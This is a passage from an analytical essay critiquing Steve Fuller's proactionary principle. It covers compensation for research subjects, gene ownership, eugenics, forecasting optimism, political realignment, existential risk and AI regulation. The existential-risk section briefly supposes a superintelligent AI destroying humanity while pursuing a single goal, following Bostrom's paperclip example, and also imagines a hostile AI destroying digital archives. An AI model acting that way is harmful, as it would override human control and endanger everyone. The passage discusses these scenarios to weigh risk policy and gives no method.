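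If a volunteer dies, any compensation can only go to someone else. Fuller answers that the value of a life does not lie only in living it, and that society should reward risk-takers in ways that "keep their spirit alive". The Utopia or Dystopia review compares this to how nations honour dead soldiers. Such recognition offers little to a volunteer who enrolled in the hope of a cure, though it might console one who did so for the sake of science.

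Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, thinks the more basic problem is Fuller's theology. In the later book that Lynch reviews, Fuller uses theodicy, the attempt to reconcile a good God with the existence of suffering, as a model for treating errors and even evils as lessons on the way to a just world. Fuller writes that "total knowledge will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it". Lynch replies that such reasoning can excuse any amount of suffering. He expects many people to suffer in experiments that enhance a few, while Fuller's followers treat the planet and its other species as no more than a launching pad.

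In the drug trial the few suffer for the many, so Lynch's prediction does not hold for all research. It is more plausible for enhancements, which the rich would probably buy first. His objection to theodicy is stronger, because theodicy conflicts with compensation. If the benefit to later patients justifies the damage to five people's livers, nobody owes those five people anything. Fuller needs the injured to be owed compensation even when the experiment was worth it, and theodicy does not support that.

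Lynch would instead ground social epistemology in evolutionary science and take a precautionary, ecological approach that treats people as dependent on their bodies, societies and environment. He does not explain how to decide a case like the drug trial under this approach, where precaution can also harm people. But he identifies a gap in Fuller's scheme, since a river or an animal species cannot receive a payment.

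### Owning a genome

Research can also take something from people without injuring them. A company might find that several families share a gene variant that protects against heart disease, develop a profitable drug from their samples, and pay them nothing. Fuller and Lipińska's remedy is "hedgenetics", which they define as "a collective right to gene ownership compatible with the duty of genetic stewardship". The name comes from hedge funds. People who share a gene could pool their rights to protect themselves against changes in its value, just as investors hedge against losses.

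The proposal requires the law to let people patent genes. Fuller and Lipińska argue that without patents there is no regulation, so nobody can invoke the law against abuse. But contract, privacy and research law can restrict what companies do with a sample even if nobody owns the gene. David and Meredith also see a paradox in treating genes as intellectual property at all when groups hold them collectively so that companies can't enclose them. One possible answer is that owners can charge for access to the genes, which they couldn't do if the genes were in the public domain.

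Scalambrino admires the book but has a more practical worry. Legislators would have to allow gene patents before giving them to the people who carry the genes, and if they stopped after the first step, companies would own more than they do now. He also doubts that people who agreed to treat their genes as capital would want popular opinion to control them. In the drug example, one family might refuse to cooperate and be outvoted by the others. And since Fuller says in the interview that owners would be "held responsible" for their genomes, a right meant to protect them could become an obligation to supply samples.

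Fuller and Lipińska openly acknowledge the history behind these ideas. One chapter title in *The Proactionary Imperative* (Fuller and Lipińska, 2014) refers to recovering "the science of eugenics", and they write in the text, "Yes, this is eugenics". They distinguish their version from the coercive eugenics of authoritarian states and from a free market in "designer babies". In the interview, Fuller adds that a proactionary outlook, including eugenic policies, was integral to the Fabian and Progressive reforms that created the British and American welfare states.

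That ancestry does little to help Fuller's case, because democracies also used coercion. Many American Progressives supported compulsory sterilisation, and state governments sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. David and Meredith call the distinction between oppressive and liberating eugenics "contested". The blogger at Utopia or Dystopia finds it odd that a book about eugenics hardly discusses protections for children, who would live with the results of other people's choices.

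Fuller thinks the book's worldview most threatens people who "simply wish to remain 'unenhanced'" and keep the dignity that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants them. He says we need to watch what happens to them. This concession is important because a compensation scheme does nothing for someone who took no risk and has fallen behind those who did.

His later work makes the worry more pressing. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, quotes a 2019 book in which Fuller imagines a "Republic of Humanity" that could admit or expel humans, animals and machines. A being would earn rights through its "capacity for self-assertion", by leaving its mark and not merely adapting. Thomas concludes that those at the bottom would have no right to exist, though the words he quotes don't go that far. Still, a person who only wants to stay as they are would have a weak claim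 to rights under this test.

### Promises that outrun results

Fuller also concedes that the proactionary principle has not "been sold especially well". He partly blames transhumanists who describe speculative treatments, such as neural therapies to raise intelligence, as a small step beyond routine medicine, so they seem to be playing down real risks. He would admit the risks at the start, as informed consent requires, and appeal to people's courage.

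This is difficult to reconcile with what he says about engineering "megaprojects" in the same interview. Their promoters overestimate the benefits, and Fuller thinks this "compensates for an underestimation of the costs". The projects get finished, which might not have happened with correct estimates. But the two errors do not offset each other, because both make a project look better than it is.

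In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman proposed a related theory, in which planners' errors can offset each other. He described a "hiding hand" that conceals difficulties from planners. They begin a project because they underestimate its costs, but they also underestimate their own ingenuity, which later rescues the project and produces unexpectedly large benefits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this on 2,062 dams, roads, railways and other projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39 per cent higher than estimated, and benefits, measured mainly by use in the first year, were about 10 per cent lower than estimated.

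Only 327 of the projects had data on both costs and benefits. In 22 per cent of these, the benefits exceeded the forecast by more than the costs did, as Hirschman would expect. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 per cent more than planned but brought 90 per cent more benefit. The usual project was more like the average railway, which cost 40 per cent more than planned and carried 34 per cent fewer passengers. So Fuller describes the promoters accurately, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein use the word "malevolent" for this combination of underestimated costs and overestimated benefits.

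Projects outside the 22 per cent can still be worth building. If planners expect a railway to return £3 for every £1 spent, forecasting errors of average size for railways reduce the return to about £1.41, which is still a gain. If they expect £1.20, the return falls to 57p, which is a loss. But officials with correct figures would have built the first railway and rejected the second. Optimism improves decisions only if officials are so timid that they would otherwise turn down good projects. Hirschman believed that many were, and Fuller could say the same. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data cannot settle this, because they cover only projects that were built, not those that officials rejected after seeing honest estimates.

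A later survey by Lavagnon Ika seems to favour Hirschman. Ika asked World Bank supervisors about 161 projects and found Hirschman's pattern four times as common as the malevolent one. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replies that Ika relied on supervisors' memories of their own projects, and counted four of the seven points on his scale as success and three as failure. Measured costs and traffic are better evidence than these ratings. Infrastructure may still be a poor guide to research, where one discovery can make up for many failures.

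Promoters' optimism could leave Fuller's compensation fund short of money. If a treatment injures more people than its promoters predicted and helps fewer, the fund faces more claims and has less money to pay them. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein recommend rewarding forecasters who are right and punishing those who are wrong. A proactionary state could do this by making promoters deposit money to cover the harms they say won't happen.

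### Up, Down, left and right

Fuller expects support for all this from both the left and the right. In 2012 he forecast that the political spectrum would rotate by 90 degrees. Libertarians from the right and technocrats from the left would form a proactionary pole, and conservationists from the right and communitarians from the left would form a precautionary one. He also calls the proactionary camp Up-wingers and the precautionary camp Down-wingers. "Up-wing" comes from a 1973 manifesto by the futurist FM-2030, who used it to mean refusing to accept any human limit as permanent. Thomas observes that Fuller and Lipińska turned this vision of a distant future into a label for present-day politics.

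Some later events fit the forecast. In 2025 the political scientist Dan Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, described a split between "tech" and "green" factions in Donald Trump's movement and a similar one on the left. He quotes Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attacking technology billionaires as "techno-feudalists" who care nothing for human beings. David and Meredith doubt such divisions are new, since the left had its technocratic Fabians and its romantic socialists more than a century ago. Zimmer does not think left and right are disappearing either. He adds Up and Down as a second axis, defined by what people think life is. Up-wingers see life as information processing that can expand beyond biology, and Down-wingers see it as a complex system to keep in balance.

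Thomas is more worried about who holds power. He argues that Up-wing ideas now influence the large technology companies and the US government, where they serve billionaires who want to escape taxes, regulation and democratic control. He mentions zones with their own laws and little democratic oversight, which Fuller's research ships would resemble. Thomas accepts that the Up/Down axis may be useful alongside other political distinctions, but he wants Down-wingers to reject the idea that Up and Down are the political poles of the future. He argues that people do not have to choose between technological progress and giving technology up. He also thinks Up-wing politics presents technology as salvation and so neglects questions of justice and equality.

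David and Meredith credit Fuller's own programme with adding equity and justice to transhumanism, so this is not a fair description of it. But it does count against his forecast of a coalition. According to Thomas, the libertarians have found powerful allies on the authoritarian right, not among technocrats who want to rebuild the welfare state. Companies could get the permissive rules Fuller wants without the compensation.

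Zimmer's compass also separates optimism about technology from opposition to precaution, two views that Fuller joins. Zimmer places the Future of Life Institute on the Up side, in the same row as mainstream transhumanism, although the institute campaigns for caution about AI and in 2023 called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems. Further up, Zimmer puts effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to develop AI as fast as possible and without regulation. Both groups hope that technology will transform human life, but they disagree about whether its developers should have to show that it is safe. Fuller could call the institute Down-wing because it is precautionary, but he would then be grouping transhumanists with green parties that want to end economic growth.

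## Existential risk and artificial intelligence

Fuller's scheme for compensating the injured assumes that people survive a failed experiment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of contemporary transhumanism, thinks some technologies could leave no survivors. He studies existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about an artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In his best-known example, such a machine has the single goal of making paperclips, and it destroys humanity as a side effect of turning the whole planet into them.

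Fuller answered Bostrom in two essays written in 2015 and 2016 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism.

### Fuller's objections to Bostrom

In the 2015 essay, Fuller calls Bostrom's approach "un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk only as a threat. Bostrom asks how to prevent the worst outcome, while Fuller would also ask what new prospects a superintelligence might open up. He also thinks Bostrom starts from the wrong disaster. In his view, a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and it would give the survivors a chance to pursue ideals that ordinary politics had blocked.

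Fuller is probably right that a catastrophe with survivors is likelier than extinction, but extinction could still matter more. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only extinction prevents all later generations. People who care only about those now alive can reject Parfit's argument. But the benefits Fuller expects from a catastrophe all go to survivors, so extinction would bring none of them.

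In the second IEET essay, Fuller compares worry about existential risk to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that even doubters should believe in God, because the alternative might be eternal damnation. Fuller thinks the prospect of extinction persuades people in the same way, with the size of the disaster making up for how unlikely it is. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the more modest rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An airline can accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a suitcase but not of a crash. Under Price's rule, people can still ignore a disaster if its probability is low enough, whereas Pascal's stakes are infinite and so outweigh any probability, however low. Bostrom doesn't describe the disaster as very unlikely, either, and titles one of his chapters "Is the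 default outcome doom?" Fuller therefore has to show that the probability is tiny, which he can't do by comparing the worry to Pascal's wager.

Fuller's one reason for thinking so is that humans are too weak to create a weapon that could annihilate everyone, yet strong enough to recover from their errors of design and judgement. He gives no evidence for either claim. The first also does not address Bostrom's argument that people only have to build a machine that can improve itself, because the machine could then develop the ability to annihilate everyone.

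Fuller next questions the line between people and machines, asking, "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" People already live partly through their technology, and Fuller thinks that being human depends on having a certain kind of mind, which might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. If humans and machines merge, no separate machine is left to destroy humanity. But Bostrom did consider brain implants in *Superintelligence*. He doubted that they would produce a superintelligence first, partly because surgery is risky and people can already get information from a computer screen. Merging with machines protects people only if it happens before someone builds a dangerous separate machine.

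For Fuller, the main existential risk is "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want whatever future they think is likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. Someone who expects machines to replace human conversation might decide that conversation was never worth much. This danger is real, but it undermines Fuller's own standard of success. He says a society has come through a radical change well if people, perhaps of the next generation, have learned to see the change as positive, though he admits that those who died in the transition or grew up before it might disagree. If people tend to approve of whatever happens to them, their approval is poor evidence that the change was good.

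### Planning for the day after

Fuller's alternative is precipitatory governance, which he named in 2018 but had mostly worked out in the 2016 essay. His model is Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn estimated how long the United States would need to recover from wars of different sizes, from one year if two million people died to a century if 160 million did. Fuller applies the idea to a world that has lost between a quarter and half of its people. He wants governments to develop now what survivors would need on the day after Doomsday. He thinks this is politically easier than trying to prevent Doomsday through measures such as unilateral disarmament. People could also use the inventions if the disaster never came.

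To decide what to develop, Fuller would have social scientists describe disasters that might emerge when separate, harmless trends interact, and ask experts and ordinary people which losses would matter most. Innovation policy would then look for ways to preserve or improve those things. For example, if people most feared losing clean water in a power cut, a government might pay for better hand-pumped filters, which villages without electricity could use straight away.

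Fuller also borrows a distinction from the archaeology of hunting weapons. A "reliable" tool is strong enough to withstand every stress its maker anticipated, while a "maintainable" tool has parts that are easy to replace when they break. Fuller prefers a maintainable society, because nobody can anticipate every disaster. (In the 2015 essay he had praised "overdesign", which in 2016 he attributes to reliable tools.) But the archaeologist Peter Bleed, whose 1986 article Fuller cites, argued that hunters need reliable weapons when the consequences of failure are serious. By that standard, a society needs reliable protection against extinction, because it can repair what breaks only if some people survive.

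Fuller expects a good recovery because he accepts the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's argument that countries that industrialise late have an advantage, since they can copy their predecessors' best methods and skip their mistakes. Fuller thinks survivors of a global catastrophe could likewise learn from the lost civilisation, and he cites how well West Germany and Japan did after losing the Second World War. In the 2018 paper he adds a condition missing from the 2016 essay, that the record of human knowledge must remain "relatively intact". He calls this "not a trivial assumption" but thinks digital archives make it more plausible.

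The proviso is not enough, because a global catastrophe would leave no advanced economy intact to help with recovery. Gerschenkron's latecomers could buy machines, borrow money and hire engineers from advanced neighbours, and West Germany and Japan recovered with help from an American economy that the war had left undamaged. Digital archives also need electricity, working computers and people who know how to use them, and a hostile AI would be well placed to destroy the archives.

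Precipitatory governance also has a political purpose, which Fuller describes as insurance against a backlash to innovation after a catastrophe. He thinks a society has a duty to keep innovating even when particular innovations have ended in disaster. He admits that this comes "perilously close to reducing material harm to a failure of imagination".

### The Cold War record

Fuller says that Cold War policymakers largely followed Kahn's advice, and that the internet and the wealth of Silicon Valley were among the results. His claim is partly true of the internet. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a communication network to survive a nuclear attack. It would have had no centre, and it would have split messages into small blocks that could travel by different routes, but nobody built it. When the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started the internet's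 forerunner in 1969, it wanted to let researchers in different places share scarce computers. Charles Herzfeld, who had directed the agency when the project began, later denied that its purpose was to survive a nuclear attack. But the agency's engineers knew Baran's work and used similar methods, so an important idea behind the internet did come from nuclear planning.

Even Baran was trying to deter a Soviet attack by ensuring that American commanders could retaliate, not planning for the aftermath. Silicon Valley's early military income came from similar work. In 1962 the federal government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft.

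Fuller also says Kahn's scenarios provided grounds in the 1960s for promoting racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments. He gives no evidence, and there are better explanations. After years of civil rights campaigning, the US Supreme Court struck down bans on mixed marriage in 1967 because they violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

Kahn did want a large programme of civil defence, but Congress repeatedly cut the money for it. He thought shelters would also help prevent war by strengthening deterrence, because a country that could survive a nuclear war could threaten one more convincingly. In the same book he discussed a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy all human life. He guessed that a determined country could build one within about ten years, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. Kahn, whom Fuller takes as a model, therefore did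 not share Fuller's confidence that people can't make something that kills everyone.

Deterrence probably did more than recovery planning to prevent a nuclear war, and arms control may have helped too. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles. They were also lucky. During the Cuban crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov reportedly refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged that a computer's report of incoming missiles was a false alarm. Nobody can say how much deterrence, arms control and luck each contributed.

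Some opponents of AI regulation treat the same history as a series of failed prophecies. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at "three to one against survival". Humanity's survival is weaker evidence against Russell than it seems. Suppose someone in 1963 thought that Russell's 25 per cent chance of survival and an optimist's 95 per cent were equally likely to be right. Learning that humanity had survived should lower their confidence in Russell's figure from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent, which is a large change but does not refute him. And if humanity had died out, nobody would have been left to record his forecast as a success.

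### The chance of ruin

Rupert Read, Fuller's opponent in the Warwick debate, thinks Fuller's approach cannot handle extinction. In his short essay *Precaution vs Promethean*, which names Fuller as an able representative of the other side, Read writes that it would be "wrong to gamble, where our very future is at stake". He also argues that nobody can have evidence of things that have not happened yet. This poses a difficulty for Fuller, whose rule requires critics to show that damage is probable, because the only conclusive evidence that a technology could kill everyone would be that it had done so.

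Read worked out the principle behind this with the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They define ruin as total failure from which a system cannot recover, and argue that if people keep taking small risks of ruin, the risks add up to certain and irreversible harm. They would therefore forbid an action suspected of causing severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They leave other risks to ordinary methods, and regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and well understood.

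Suppose each new venture has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The chance of surviving one venture is 99 per cent, and the chance of surviving 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of surviving 200 is about 13 per cent.

An average can hide the risk of extinction. If every successful venture makes humanity 5 per cent richer, people who survive 100 ventures will be about 131 times as rich as before. Averaged over all outcomes, including extinction, humanity ends up 48 times as rich, which makes the ventures look like an excellent bet. Yet in 63 per cent of cases nobody survives to benefit or be compensated. If the bad outcome only halved humanity's wealth, 99 successes and one such loss would still leave people about 63 times as rich. Fuller's advice to take risks and learn from losses works well when humanity can recover from a loss like this, but it fails when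 a loss means extinction.

Fuller cites Taleb as an ally in the 2015 essay, borrowing his term "antifragility" for the capacity to gain from shocks. Antifragility is compatible with the proactionary principle only if the shocks are survivable. A city's restaurants may improve because some of them fail and their rivals can learn from the mistakes, but humanity has no rivals that could learn from its extinction. Fuller himself compares humanity to a seasoned gambler, on the condition that it never loses more than it can bear. If he applied that condition strictly, he would have to accept precaution against ruin as an exception to the proactionary principle.

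Read's objection does not depend on Bostrom's outlook. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on his website, Read rejects as fanciful the view that the main moral priority is to protect a future lasting millions or trillions of years. Someone can object to gambling with the lives of today's children without taking their remote descendants into account. Read also does not accept that caution is cowardly. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan follow Aristotle in placing courage between fear and recklessness, and argue that missing a real danger is usually far worse than raising a false alarm.

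Fuller can dispute the 1 per cent risk on which the arithmetic depends. Most innovations have no plausible way of killing everyone, so they add nothing to the total risk. Even for dangerous ventures, ruin is inevitable only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If people learn from each one and halve the chance of extinction every time, from 1 per cent to 0.5 and then 0.25, their chance of surviving all future ventures is about 98 per cent. Taleb and colleagues also want severe limits on genetically modified crops, although it's hard to see how such a crop could destroy humanity. If a suspicion of global harm is enough to stop a technology, Fuller's comparison with Pascal becomes fair.

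Refusing to innovate might carry its own risk of ruin. Suppose natural disasters such as asteroid strikes have a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, and a technology with a one-off 1 per cent risk of doing the same would remove that danger for good. After about a century, the risk avoided would equal the risk taken. After a thousand years, a society that refused the technology would have had about a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But the actual natural risk must be much lower. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and at one in 10,000 a year its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in ten trillion. Only survivors can look back on such a record, which weakens this evidence somewhat. The case against stagnation therefore has to rest mainly on dangers that people have already created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and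 on whether new technology would reduce them.

### Applying the principle to AI

Max More applied his proactionary principle to AI in a January 2026 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants a global halt. The organisers' notice, *AI and Human Change*, presents the principle as progress guided by informed risk-taking. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a sympathetic account by a transhumanist, reports that More stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). He said that everyone is dying of old age and that such an AI could help.

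About 60 million people die each year, perhaps two-thirds of them from causes linked to ageing. If the AI would end those deaths at once, each year of delay would mean 40 million deaths it could have prevented. But a one-in-200 chance of killing all eight billion people alive also amounts to 40 million deaths on average. So even on More's most hopeful assumption, and without counting future generations, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, made a related objection to an earlier essay by More, which he read as implying that humanity must either stop advanced AI or hurry towards it, although a short delay to make AI safer is also possible.

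Fuller has been less alarmed than Yudkowsky and less insistent than More. In his contribution to Peters, Jackson and colleagues' *AI and the future of humanity* (2023), he grants that AI could threaten the whole species if people built it into enough parts of life. He doubts this will happen, because the AI market is "relatively heterogeneous" except perhaps in China. If a badly designed system did cause a global catastrophe, he would blame human error and see no reason to call the machine a superintelligence.

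Variety helps if a catastrophe requires many systems to fail together, since a flaw in one company's model may not exist in another's. But if one failure is enough, variety makes things worse, since ten companies that each run an independent 1 per cent risk create a combined risk of almost 10 per cent. Fuller's point about blame is reasonable, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. Read's objection applies to any machine that can kill everyone, regardless of its intelligence.

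On the Futures Podcast episode *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* in November 2025, Fuller talked about AI mainly as an opportunity. He said that people have fed AI their own writing, so it is not a "foreign entity" consuming human minds. He estimated that about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less unread or uncited, and he hopes AI will search them without academics' prejudices and find answers that everyone missed. This fits his older view that humans and machines are merging. But an AI trained on human writing can still have dangerous aims, since people have also written a great deal about deception and war.

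Fuller can cite research that casts doubt on the more confident forecasts of existential risk from AI. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review in which Jascha Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". However, weak arguments for the risk do not show that it is absent.

Reassuring tests of current models would not settle the question either. An evaluator might judge that a company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because they are not yet capable enough. That would support Fuller about those models, but it would give little reason to expect later ones to be safe, because companies are working to make their models more capable. Repeated ventures would be survivable if the risk shrank each time, but if safeguards don't improve as quickly as capabilities, the risk will rise with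 each new model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse Fuller's burden of proof for the most capable AI by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), had not become US law as of early December. The practical difference would depend on what the regulator accepted as proof. An evaluator's best guess that the risk is low might be enough. If the regulator wanted catastrophe confidently ruled out, the developer would have to wait, whereas under Fuller's rule it could release the model unless someone showed that catastrophe was probable.
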